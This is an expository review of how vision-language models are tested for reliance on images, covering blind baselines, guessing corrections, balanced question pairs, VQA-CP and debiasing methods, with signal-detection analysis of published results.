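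Models trained on VQA, the first large visual question answering dataset (2015), could often answer from the question alone, as Singla, Garg and colleagues recount in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026). The dataset's 2017 successor tried to prevent this with balanced pairs of images. By 2024, language models had gained enough knowledge for the problem to return. MMStar's developers found that models could solve a substantial fraction of the questions in popular benchmarks without the image, so they kept only questions that seemed to need it. MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions from 30 subjects, also leaves out questions that text-only models could solve. These filters become less effective as models improve, because they remove only the questions that models could answer without the image when the benchmark was made.

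### Frontier models without images

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, with and without the images. The three general benchmarks were MMMU-Pro and two collections of questions about videos. The others were VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (medical examinations). The prompts stayed the same when the images were removed, so they still referred to an image and, on five of the six benchmarks, told the model that it must choose an answer. Many of the replies confidently described images that the models had not been given.

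Without the images, the models kept 70 to 80% of their normal accuracy on average. The share ranged from 60 to 99% across benchmarks, with the medical ones at the upper end. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 48% of MMMU-Pro questions without the images, almost twice what guessing would give, although the test's developers had tried to remove questions that could be answered from the text alone.

Asadi and colleagues also report that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without the images was larger than the gain from adding them. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because random guessing would correctly answer about half of VQA-RAD's 430 yes-or-no questions, leaving at most about 50 points for the images to add. Even a model that read X-rays perfectly, but guessed at random without them, would score about as many points without the images as it gained from them.

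### Taking out the lucky guesses

Dividing blind accuracy by normal accuracy has the same weakness, because both numbers include lucky guesses. A common correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. If g is the accuracy of random guessing, then

share known = (accuracy − g) / (1 − g)

*MicroVQA* (Burgess, Nirschl and colleagues, 2025) puts random guessing at 22.0%, because most of its 1,042 questions have five options but some have four. GPT-5.1 answered 456 questions (43.8%) correctly without the images and 61.5% with them, so its blind score was 71% of its score with images. Correcting for guessing lowers the two scores to 28% and 51%, and the ratio to 55%.

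Asadi and colleagues published blind counts for three models on three benchmarks, which allow the same calculation for each.

| Benchmark (guessing) | Model | Without images | With images | Share kept | Share kept, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (25%) | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |
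| MedXpertQA-MM (20%) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA (22%) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 55% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 55% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 22% |

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest scores with images and the lowest without them. It kept only about half of its accuracy on these three benchmarks when the images were removed, even before the correction. It would have to keep about 90% on the other three to average 70% over all six.

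The corrected figures are rough too. A model that uses the text to rule out three of five options on every question, then guesses between the other two, will be right half the time. The formula gives 37.5% as the share of questions it can answer from the text, even though the text narrowed the options on every question and never determined the answer.

### Where the clues are

Much of a model's success without the image comes from the answer options. Biologists wrote the MicroVQA questions as open questions with long answers. When Burgess and colleagues used an ordinary prompt to have a language model turn these into multiple-choice questions, GPT-4o scored 82.7% without the images and 85.1% with them. But GPT-4o rarely gave a good answer on a sample of the same questions without the options.

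Burgess and colleagues describe three kinds of shortcut, using a picture of a field and the question "What colour is the grass?" The question can contain the answer, as in "What colour is the green grass?" The wrong options can be absurd, such as pink. Or the answer can be likely, since most grass is green. The last kind of question still tests vision to some degree, because the grass in the picture might be brown.

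To remove the shortcuts, a program rewrote each question and its wrong options until GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered it wrong without the image. Questions that the program could not fix this way stayed unchanged. The rewriting made the test much harder, but OpenAI's o1 still scored 49.2% on the finished version without images, compared with 52.8% with them. Given only the options, with neither image nor question, o1 scored 37.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 44.0%, twice the rate of guessing.

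A model can also learn patterns specific to a particular test. Asadi and colleagues took Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that can't accept images, and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. On unseen test questions, it outscored every frontier vision-language model in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones.

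The comparison was uneven, since the small model had been trained on 100,000 questions from the same source and the radiologists presumably had no such practice. The model had learned which answers tend to be right in ReXVQA, and would be of no use to a patient. But the result means a high score on ReXVQA is poor evidence that a system can read X-rays.

Models may also answer some questions from memory of published tests. Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM rose when the prompt included the dataset's name. The prompts for the main blind runs on these two datasets included it.

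### Telling the model that the image is missing

A blind baseline also depends on how the tester removes the image. Asadi and colleagues added a notice to GPT-5.1's prompt telling the model that the image had been removed and that it should take its best guess. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. GPT-5.1 did better without the notice in 23 of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects and worse in 5.

They suggest that when a model answers as if it had an image, it uses hidden patterns in the test that it doesn't use when told that it is guessing. That is possible, but they didn't examine the model's internals. The notice also asked for a written reason for the answer, and a change of wording can shift a model's answers for reasons unrelated to the image, as the experiments with irrelevant sentences showed.

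Whatever the cause, the drop matters to people who build tests. The program that screened MicroVQA told the models they wouldn't get the image. If such a notice lowers scores, the screening will have missed some questions that a model can answer without the image.

Replacing the picture with a blank one can have a far larger effect. In *Ill-Posed by Design*, Meivar, Perek and colleagues (2026) asked models for the sizes of everyday objects in centimetres. Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, gave the correct size for 24.8% of the objects in one set with no image and 4.8% with a plain grey one. A tester who used only the grey image would conclude that the model knew almost nothing about object sizes.

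### Keeping only the questions that models fail blind

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean. Every model first takes the test without images. The tester then discards each question that at least one model got right and compares the models on the remaining questions, this time with images. With GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, the filter discarded about three quarters of each benchmark.

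| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

Many of the discarded questions were probably removed because a model guessed correctly. If three models guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). The figure is 53% at MicroVQA's guessing rate of 22%, and 58% with the four options of MMMU-Pro. Adding more models would remove more questions, even if none of them could answer anything from the text.

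The overlap between the models' correct answers indicates roughly how much of their success without the image was luck. If those successes were independent across models, B-Clean would have kept about 252 questions of MMMU-Pro and 354 of MedXpertQA-MM. It kept far more, so the models tended to succeed on the same questions, as one would expect if the text gives those answers away. On MicroVQA, B-Clean would have kept 219 questions if the successes were independent, and it kept 240, so they overlapped only slightly more than they would have by chance. One explanation is that the rewriting had removed the obvious clues, so the models could still narrow down the options but then had to guess.

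The score of 15.4% is below the 22% that guessing would give, and the filter may explain this. GPT-5.1 had answered all 240 remaining questions wrongly without the image, so it would have scored zero if it had ignored the images and repeated its earlier answers. The filter selects questions whose text suggests a wrong answer, and rewriting MicroVQA had already made the wrong options attractive to a reader without the image.

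The discarded questions also contain much of the evidence that GPT-5.1 used the images. It answered about 641 questions correctly with images and 456 without, so the images gained it at least 185 questions that it had failed blind. Only 37 of those are among the 240 that B-Clean kept. The other 148 or more come from 346 questions that B-Clean discarded because a Gemini model had answered them blind. GPT-5.1 failed all 346 without images and got at least 43% of them right with images. The questions that B-Clean kept may be the hardest or the least clear, so a low score on them is weak evidence about whether a model uses images in general.

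On MMMU-Pro, B-Clean produced strong evidence that models use images. All three models had answered the remaining questions wrong without the images, and with the images they got 67 to 73% of them right. Guessing again would have gotten about 25% right.

Asadi and colleagues themselves warn against treating the filtered scores as absolute, since they depend on which models took part.

### Sensitivity to the truth and sensitivity to the image

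The text-only radiology model is good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it would give the same answer whatever the X-ray showed. In signal detection terms, its sensitivity (d′) is well above zero for the truth but exactly zero for the image.

Under some assumptions, a blind baseline makes it possible to separate what the text and the image contribute to d′. Suppose that each supplies evidence about whether a chair is present, and that an ideal observer adds up their log Bayes factors. For bell curves of equal width, a cue with sensitivity d′ produces a log Bayes factor that averages +d′²/2 when the chair is there and −d′²/2 when it isn't, with a variance of d′². If the cues are independent, both the averages and the variances add up. The two combined curves are then d′²(text) + d′²(image) apart, and their width is the square root of the same sum. Dividing the distance by the width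 gives the combined sensitivity, so that

d′²(total) = d′²(text) + d′²(image)

A model might have a d′ of 1.0 without the images and 1.5 with them. If half of the right answers are "yes" and the model favors neither answer, its accuracy is Φ(d′/2), which is 69% without the images and 77% with them. This eight-point gain understates the image's own contribution, which is a d′ of √(1.5² − 1.0²), or about 1.1, slightly more than that of the text. The image alone would yield an accuracy of 71%.

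The same reasoning applies roughly to GPT-5.1 on MicroVQA. If every question has five options, each option produces its own amount of evidence, and the model picks the option with the most, then its accuracies of 43.8% without the images and 61.5% with them correspond to a d′ of about 0.8 and 1.4. That again leaves about 1.1 for the images. So a model that keeps 71% of its accuracy without images may still get more of its evidence from the images than from the text.

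These figures depend on several assumptions:

- The two cues are independent once the right answer is fixed. A misleading question must not make a misleading picture more likely, and test designers who choose tempting wrong answers can easily break this rule.
- The evidence follows bell curves of equal width, which is often wrong for detection.
- The model weights the two cues in the best possible way. The vision-language models that Xie and Alanwar tested didn't. If a model weights them badly, the image contains more information than the formula shows.
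- The blind run measures the same text evidence that the model uses when it has the image. If a model declines to answer without an image, or answers badly because of a grey one, the formula gives the image too much credit.

### When the blind score is close to zero

Singla and colleagues report results that seem to contradict *Mirage*. They took 540 images from 21 benchmarks and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write four new questions about each image. Three were based on the original question or on smaller questions about the image, and one was based on the image alone. Without the images, six open models scored between 1.5 and 9.4% on the new questions. On the questions based on the image alone, they scored 2 to 4% without the images and 10 to 42% with them.

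The low scores are more likely due to the form of the answers than to writing the questions from the image. The models apparently had to write their own answers, which another language model compared with a reference answer. They had no options to eliminate, and a random guess would almost never be right. A model that declined to answer would also have been marked wrong, while the prompts in *Mirage* required a choice. Writing questions from the image can't be the main reason, because the same models did almost as badly on the original questions, which came from ordinary benchmarks. They got 5 to 9% of those right without the images and 40 to 69% with them.

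The study had no blind scores for the leading commercial models, which have broader knowledge and might guess better. Human reviewers also corrected 42.8% of the reference answers to the questions written from the image alone, so the model that wrote those answers often seems to have misread the picture. Even so, the drop of 34 to 61 points on the original questions shows that the six models depended heavily on the images for questions of this kind.

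### A text-only model that beats models with images

Meivar and colleagues photographed 70 everyday scenes, measured objects in them with a tape measure, and asked 331 questions about the objects' sizes, such as how tall a microwave is. An answer counted as right if it was within 10% of the true size. ChatGPT 5.5 was right 36.9% of the time without the photographs. The best two of twelve open vision-language models reached 30.8% with the photographs, and one person who estimated every size from them got 39.3%.

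A photograph alone doesn't determine an object's size, because a small object nearby can look like a large one far away. A model can therefore sensibly base its answer on how tall microwaves usually are. On a second set, with 10,482 questions about nine kinds of object, the two largest open models scored 38.9% and 43.6%, compared with 32.4% for the text-only model.

ChatGPT's result shows how well a model with good general knowledge can do on this task, but it doesn't show that the open models ignored the photographs, because ChatGPT is a different model. Without an image, Qwen3-VL-235B answered 20.8% of the 331 questions correctly, ten points below its score with the photographs. LLaVA-v1.6, an older and smaller model, scored about the same without the photographs (14.0%) as with them (13.6%).

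Meivar and colleagues also hid everything in each photograph except one object. When the visible object was not the one in the question, accuracy fell reliably in 8 of the 12 models, and by 20 points in Qwen3-VL-235B. Those eight models responded to which object was visible, but there was little sign that the models used perspective to work out its size, since only one of the twelve clearly did worse when the researchers distorted the scene's geometry.

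### A route that the model may or may not take

A model that scores above chance without the image can answer some questions without seeing it, but may still use the image when it has one, just as someone who knows that most kitchens contain chairs may still look before answering. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's answers with and without the image, but treats the result only as a proxy for how the model reached them. Two identical answers can both come from the same text prior, or one can come from the text prior and the other from the picture.

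GPT-5.1 scored 17.7 points higher on MicroVQA with images than without them. Chance alone wouldn't produce so large a gain, so the images must have changed its answer on roughly 17.7% of the questions or more. For the 43.8% that it could answer without images, the comparison doesn't show what it relied on when it had them.

Training gives a model little reason to prefer the image when the text is nearly sufficient. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, describe this with a quantity from information theory:

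I(answer; image | question) = H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, image)

The information an image adds once the question is known is the entropy H (the remaining uncertainty) of the answer given the question, minus its entropy given both the question and the image. This provably equals the difference in average loss between the best possible model and the best possible model that ignores images. If "yes" and "no" are equally likely given the question and the image settles the answer, the image adds one bit. If the wording already makes "yes" 90% likely, the image adds only 0.47 bits, so learning to use it lowers the loss less than half as much.

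How much an image adds depends on the subject. Across ten domains, from chest X-rays to documents and video frames, Ahmed and colleagues found that images raised accuracy by 1.2 to 77.3 points. Without the image, at least one of five commercial models answered 46.1% of the questions correctly, though that count includes lucky guesses by any of the five.

Studies of the Japanese board examination for diagnostic radiologists show how scores with and without images have changed over time. The questions are available only to members of the country's radiological society, so models are less likely to have memorised them. *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision fails to outperform text-only GPT-4 Turbo* (Hirano, Hanaoka and colleagues, 2024) reports 41% correct without images and 45% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. A follow-up, *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language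 models*, reports 67% and 72% for o3. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* (Miki, Hirano and colleagues, 2026) reports 74.3% and 85.3% for Gemini 3 Pro. Scores without images thus rose by more than 30 points in about two years, so one model's baseline is a poor guide to the next model's.

Miki and colleagues then gave three models images that belonged to other questions in the same examination. Of 94 questions, Gemini 3 Pro got 83 right with the correct images, 72 with none and 65 with the wrong ones. GPT-5.1 got 75, 73 and 69, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 75, 76 and 71. The differences for GPT-5.1 and Claude are small enough to be chance. But with the wrong images, Gemini 3 Pro missed at least seven questions that it had answered correctly from the text alone, so the images changed its answers even when it didn't need them.

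## Tests that break the link between question and answer

Researchers test what a model relies on once it has the picture by making the text useless or misleading. Some pair the same question with two pictures that have different answers. Others train a model on one set of typical answers and test it on another, or edit an object out of a picture and then ask about that object.

### One question, two pictures

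In the original VQA dataset, "tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "yes" was right for 87% of those that began "Do you see a". In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) attribute this partly to the fact that people could see the picture when they wrote the questions. They asked about a clock tower, for example, only when the picture showed one.

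To build the next version, VQA v2, Goyal and colleagues looked for a second picture for every question. A worker saw the question, its answer and 24 similar pictures, and chose one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten other people then answered the question for the new picture. A system that receives only the text must give the same answer for both pictures, so it can be right about at most one.

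Models trained on the old dataset did worse on the new one. Accuracy fell from 48.2% to 41.4% for a question-only model and from 60.4% to 54.2% for the winner of the 2016 VQA competition, which also used the images.

Scoring by pair is stricter, because a model earns a point only if it answers correctly for both pictures. One of the better models of the time got 13.5% of the pairs right and gave the same answer to both pictures in 59.9% of all pairs. After training on the balanced pairs, it got 17.7% right and repeated its answer in 49.4%.

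VQA v2 doesn't balance every question. For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable second picture, and about 9% of the second pictures had the same answer as the first. "What color is the banana?" is a typical failure, since photographs of bananas that aren't yellow are rare. The questions with the strongest text priors are therefore among the hardest to balance with real photographs.

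*NaturalBench* (2024) extends the design to two pictures and two questions. Each question has two possible answers, and the right one changes when either the picture or the question changes. The developers searched collections of captioned photographs for pairs that older image-text models such as CLIP matched with each other's captions. ChatGPT wrote questions to distinguish the two captions, and people checked the answers against the photographs. The main English set has 7,600 combinations of a picture and a question.

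The table shows some of the results. The third column follows from the first two because, with two possible answers, a model that gives the same answer for both pictures gets exactly one right.

| | Single answers right | Both pictures right | Same answer to both pictures | All four combinations right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% | 50% | 6.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 67.3% | 37.7% | 59% | 12.7% |
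| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% | 34% | 39.6% |
| OpenAI o3 | 86.1% | 73.4% | 25% | 55.1% |
| People | 97.5% | 94.6% | 6% | 92.1% |

In almost all of the failures, the model gave the same answer for both pictures. GPT-4o and o3 got both pictures wrong in only about 1% of cases. The newest models tested date from 2025, so current ones may well do better. The developers chose pictures on which other models had made errors, so the scores don't measure how often models fail on ordinary photographs.

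### What a repeated answer means

In balanced pairs, every question comes with one picture for which "yes" is right and one for which "no" is right. A text-only system can't tell the two pictures apart, so its hit rate equals its false-alarm rate and its sensitivity (d′) is exactly zero. On POPE, by contrast, knowing which objects are common can be enough to beat chance.

A text prior can still affect the score on balanced pairs by shifting the criterion. Suppose an observer has a d′ of 2 for every question, but the wording pushes the criterion (c) to −1 for half the questions and to +1 for the other half. The observer answers 74% of the single questions correctly and gets both pictures right in 49% of the pairs. Pooled over all questions, the hit rate is 74% and the false-alarm rate is 26%, which imply a c of 0 and a d′ of only 1.3. Pooling therefore makes an observer with good vision and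 strong expectations look like one with poorer vision and no bias.

Comparing the decision margins for the two pictures removes the problem, because the wording shifts both margins equally. In this example, the picture for which "yes" is right has the higher margin in 92% of pairs.

NaturalBench made such a comparison by moving the threshold for each question until the model had to give the two pictures different answers. The share of pairs answered correctly rose from 65.0% to 94.0% for GPT-4o and from 38.6% to 86.2% for LLaVA-1.5-13B. The score from guessing also rises under this rule, from 25% to 50%, so these gains overstate the role of bias.

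It is fairer to judge the new rule only on the pairs where GPT-4o had repeated its answer, which were about 34% of all pairs. The rule made about 85% of these correct (29 of the 34 percentage points), compared with the 50% expected by chance. So in most of the pairs where the answer stayed the same, the picture had moved the probabilities in the right direction, but not far enough to change the answer.

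This adjustment requires the second picture, so it doesn't help a user with a single photograph. Developers can instead try to reduce the bias in training. For *VAPR*, Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) trained models on 30,000 pairs, each with a correct response and a slightly altered, wrong one. The yes-or-no questions had equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers. The researchers report fewer needless "yes" answers and better results on NaturalBench. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score for all four combinations had been 12.7%, and it was between 7.8% and 13.5% after training with each of five earlier methods of this general kind.

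### Reversing the usual answers

Balanced pairs make the text useless. VQA-CP, short for "VQA under Changing Priors", makes it misleading. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, created it by dividing the existing VQA questions into new training and test sets:

1. They grouped the questions by their opening words and their right answer. All "What sport" questions with the answer "tennis" formed one group.
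2. They went through the groups and assigned each one to the test set unless it was already in the training set.
3. After each step, they looked for words in the test set that the training set still lacked, and moved the unassigned group with the most of these words into training.
4. When the test set held about a third of the data, they put the remaining groups into training.

No combination of a question's opening words and its answer occurs in both the training set and the test set. In the first version, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. In the second version, the most common answer is "tennis" in training and "baseball" in the test. The training set still covers about 95% of the test answers, so a model can learn what skiing looks like from other kinds of question.

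Agrawal and colleagues trained and tested each model on the ordinary datasets and again on the new sets. They developed GVQA, the last model in the table.

| Model | VQA v1 | VQA-CP v1 | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer for the opening words | 35.1% | 8.4% | 32.1% | 8.8% |
| Question only | 48.2% | 20.2% | 43.0% | 16.0% |
| Question and image, basic model | 54.4% | 23.5% | 51.6% | 19.7% |
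| Neural Module Networks | 54.8% | 29.6% | 51.6% | 27.5% |
| Stacked Attention Networks | 55.9% | 26.9% | 52.0% | 25.0% |
| Multimodal Compact Bilinear Pooling | 61.0% | 34.4% | 59.7% | 36.3% |
| GVQA | 51.1% | 39.2% | 48.2% | 31.3% |

The strongest ordinary model correctly answered 77.9% of the yes-or-no questions in VQA v2 but only 41.0% of those in VQA-CP v2, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing.

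A poorly placed criterion can produce such a fall without any loss of sensitivity. An observer with a d′ of 1 who trains on questions to which "yes" is right 80% of the time does best with a criterion of −1.4, which gives 81% accuracy. If "yes" is right only 20% of the time in the test, the same criterion gives 34%. A criterion of 0 would give 69% in both settings, and a criterion of +1.4 would give 81% in the test. A method can therefore more than double the test score by moving the criterion alone, with no gain in sensitivity. VQA-CP is more extreme than this example because it puts all questions with the same opening words and the answer "yes" in the same set.

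GVQA is designed to prevent the problem by dividing the work between separate parts. One part lists what it recognises in the picture, without access to the question's opening words. Another predicts from the question what kind of answer is needed, such as a colour. For a yes-or-no question such as "Is the person wearing shorts?", the model picks out the word "shorts" and checks whether the visual part has recognised any.

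GVQA, which builds on Stacked Attention Networks, scored 12.4 points higher than that model on VQA-CP v1 but 4.7 points lower on the ordinary VQA v1. Nearly all of the gain on VQA-CP v1 came from yes-or-no questions, where accuracy rose from 35.3% to 64.7%. On questions with neither a yes-or-no answer nor a number, such as those about colours and sports, it rose from 24.7% to 24.9%. GVQA therefore removed much of the bias in yes-or-no answers, but there is little sign that it recognised more in the pictures.

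### Training a model not to rely on the question

Later methods kept the ordinary models and changed the training. Many used a second model that receives only the question, to show what the main model could answer from the text alone.

*Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee, 2018) applies adversarial training to VQA by giving the main model and a question-only model opposing goals. The question-only model learns to predict the answer from the main model's internal summary of the question. The main model learns to answer correctly while making that summary less useful for the question-only model's prediction.

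Adversarial regularization can remove too much of the link between question and answer. *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering* (Grand and Belinkov, 2019) describes a model that answered "beach" to a question that called for an animal. A question's wording indicates both what kind of answer makes sense and which answer is common, and the training had weakened the model's use of both.

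In *RUBi*, Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019) use the question-only model to change how much the main model learns from each example. During training, they multiply the main model's scores by a mask that the question-only model produces. If the question alone points to the right answer, the mask makes the combined prediction correct, and the main model has little left to learn. If the question suggests a wrong answer, the error is large and the main model has to learn more from the picture. They remove the mask after training.

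Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, combine the two models more directly. Let b be the probability that the question-only model gives an answer, and p the probability from the main model. Training adjusts p so that their product fits the right answers:

combined(answer) = p(answer) × b(answer) / sum of p × b over all answers

At test time, only p counts.

Suppose the question is "What sport is this?" and the only possible answers are "tennis" and "skiing". The question-only model gives "tennis" 90%, and the main model starts at 50% for each. The combined probability of the right answer is then 90% for a photograph of tennis, with a loss of 0.11, and 10% for a photograph of skiing, with a loss of 2.30. The main model would have to give "skiing" 90% to bring the combined probability to 50%. It therefore learns most from photographs where the question alone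 suggests the wrong answer.

In log-odds, the product is the sum of the question's contribution and the main model's, just as Bayes' rule adds visual evidence to a text prior. Ideally, the main model's output therefore ends up reflecting only the visual evidence.

Leaving out the prior can be a mistake, however. Suppose a blurred photograph favours skiing by 3 to 1. Combined with the prior of 9 to 1 for tennis, this makes "tennis" the best answer, at 75%. The main model alone would output "skiing", also at 75%, which is the better answer only if the prior no longer holds, as in VQA-CP. A higher score on VQA-CP therefore doesn't by itself show that a model makes better use of pictures.

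### High scores without better vision

Teney, Kafle and colleagues showed in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) how easily a method could exploit the reversal. They wrote a program that uses only the opening words of the question and ignores the picture. It looks up how often each answer followed those words in training, inverts the frequencies so that rare answers become likely, and draws an answer at random from the result. The program answered 83% of the yes-or-no questions in VQA-CP v2 correctly, more than any published method in the comparison.

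They also took an ordinary model and forbade whichever answer it scored highest. Its accuracy on yes-or-no questions rose from 43% to 82%.

| Method | VQA-CP v2, all | Yes or no | Number | Other | VQA v2, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 38.8% | 43.0% | 12.2% | 44.0% | 59.9% |
| GVQA | 31.3% | 58.0% | 13.7% | 22.1% | 48.2% |
| Adversarial training | 41.2% | 65.5% | 15.5% | 35.5% | 62.8% |
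| RUBi | 47.1% | 68.7% | 20.3% | 43.2% | 61.2% |
| Product with a question-only model (a refined version) | 52.0% | 72.6% | 31.1% | 47.0% | 56.4% |
| Random guesses from inverted frequencies | 31.8% | 83.3% | 49.3% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Ordinary model, top answer forbidden | 40.6% | 82.4% | 27.6% | 22.3% | 31.8% |

The published methods used different underlying models, so small differences between the rows mean little. But the large gains are in the yes-or-no and number columns, where knowing about the reversal helps most. "Other" questions have so many possible answers that inverted guessing is almost never right. On these questions, RUBi did no better than the ordinary model in the table, and the product method scored three points higher than the ordinary model.

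Two common practices hid the problem. VQA-CP has no official validation set for choosing settings, so most developers chose the ones that scored best on the test set. Many also retrained their method on VQA v2 to check that it still worked under normal conditions. The answers in VQA v2 are much more balanced, so learning to invert their frequencies has little effect there.

Teney and colleagues held back 8,000 training questions and tested the same model on those and on the reversed set. They trained the model with a simple method of their own, which pairs questions with random pictures and penalises the model for giving the right answer anyway. At a strong setting, the model scored 55.4% on VQA-CP, higher than any score in the table, but its accuracy on the held-back questions fell from 64.7% to 54.2%. Retraining on VQA v2 would have largely hidden that loss.

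A milder setting raised accuracy on "other" questions from 44.0% to 46.0% and lowered it on the held-back ones from 55.7% to 53.4%. Teney and colleagues see some real improvement at such settings, but it is far smaller than the gain in overall scores.

Another group of methods trained models to rely on the image regions that people had marked as relevant to each question. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!*, found that training models to rely on irrelevant regions helped about as much. The gains apparently came from generally limiting how closely the models fitted their training data. A simple method that used no markings did about as well as the best of these methods.

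In *MUTANT*, Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues (2020) trained models on edited examples, without using the reversed frequencies. For instance, they removed a person from a photograph or inverted an object's colour, and changed the answer to match. With LXMERT, a stronger underlying model, this training raised the score on VQA-CP v2 from 46.2% to 69.5%.

Yes-or-no questions again improved the most, from 42.8% to 93.2%, while "other" questions rose from 55.5% to 57.8%. Removing all the relevant objects turns a "yes" into a "no", so the edited examples probably supplied answers that the training set had lacked. This is good evidence that varied examples correct a bias in the answers. The smaller gain on "other" questions is more relevant to whether the model uses pictures better.

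*Roses Are Red, Violets Are Blue... but Should VQA Expect Them To?* (2020) introduced GQA-OOD, a test without the global reversal. It leaves the training data of an existing dataset, GQA, unchanged and sorts the test questions by how common the right answer is in its context. "Red" is a common answer for a rose and a rare one for a violet, so a model can't gain by avoiding "red" everywhere. GQA-OOD also has a validation set with the same kind of shift, so developers don't need to tune on the test set. According to a survey, *Visual Question Answering* (2023), none of the bias-reduction methods tried on GQA-OOD improved accuracy on the rare answers.

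### What carries over to current models

VQA-CP works as intended only if a model has learned its answer frequencies from the VQA-CP training set. Current vision-language models learn from huge collections of text and images, which may include VQA questions from both the training and test sets. Their default answers also come mostly from general knowledge, such as that bananas are yellow, and redistributing one dataset's questions doesn't reverse them. The large accuracy drops reported in 2017 therefore don't show how much a 2026 model relies on text.

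A model can again learn to answer without the image when developers train it on questions like those in the test. *NaturalBench* trained GPT-3.5, without images, on half of the questions and answers in each of six popular benchmarks. On the other half, GPT-3.5 did far better than chance and sometimes matched a LLaVA model that had trained with the images. MMStar had been filtered to remove questions that language models could answer without the images, but "yes" was still three times as likely as "no" to be the right answer to its yes-or-no questions. The same kind of training on NaturalBench's own questions didn't lift GPT-3.5 above chance.

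Balanced pairs and tests with rare answers are useful for any model because they require no assumptions about its training data. A rare answer can still be hard for reasons other than the text prior, for instance because the model has seen few pictures of blue roses. With balanced pairs, the tester can compare the margins to see whether the picture had any effect.

### Taking away parts of the picture

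Another way to test whether an answer depends on visual information is to remove some of that information. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) first did this inside open models, deleting a random selection of the visual tokens for 300 questions from POPE. With 75% of the tokens deleted, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B dropped by only about three points. Two larger models showed no steady decline as the share of deleted tokens grew.

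This is weak evidence that the models don't need the picture. Lan and colleagues point out that the vision encoder has already mixed information from different patches, so the remaining tokens can still carry information about parts of the image whose own tokens were removed. A model that starts with 576 tokens still has 144, scattered over the whole picture, which may be enough to decide whether there is a chair.

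Blackening the picture itself avoids this problem. When three quarters of each photograph was black, the accuracy of seven models fell from 94–98% to 76–81%. The supplement to *Seeing without Looking* gives error rates for a version of the test that also allowed the answer "unknown". Two of the models never chose that answer, so their d′ and c can be calculated directly from these rates.

| Model and picture | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
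|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, whole picture | 92.0% | 4.0% | 3.2 | 0.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, three quarters black | 61.1% | 4.6% | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, whole picture | 95.3% | 1.3% | 3.9 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, three quarters black | 57.7% | 4.0% | 1.9 | 0.8 |

The values are rough because each false-alarm rate rests on two to seven answers. Still, both models lost more than a third of their sensitivity, a larger loss than an accuracy of nearly 80% suggests. They also shifted toward answering no. The models mostly missed objects that were no longer visible, whereas filling in the missing parts from expectations about common objects should have sharply increased false alarms.

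In the condition that Lan and colleagues call "no image", the models received a completely black picture, and their accuracy fell to between 50% and 57%. In the version with the "unknown" option, four of the seven models answered "no" to all 300 questions. A black picture shows no chair, so "no" is a sensible answer to it. These results are therefore weak evidence of what the models would expect without any picture, or of whether the questions alone give any clue to the answers.

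### Removing or replacing the object

Lan and colleagues then changed only the object in question, in photographs that contained it. One program located the object and another traced its outline. In one version they blackened just the object's pixels, and in another they blackened the whole rectangle around it. In a third, an image generator replaced the object with something unrelated, and people checked the results. This left 117 usable photographs.

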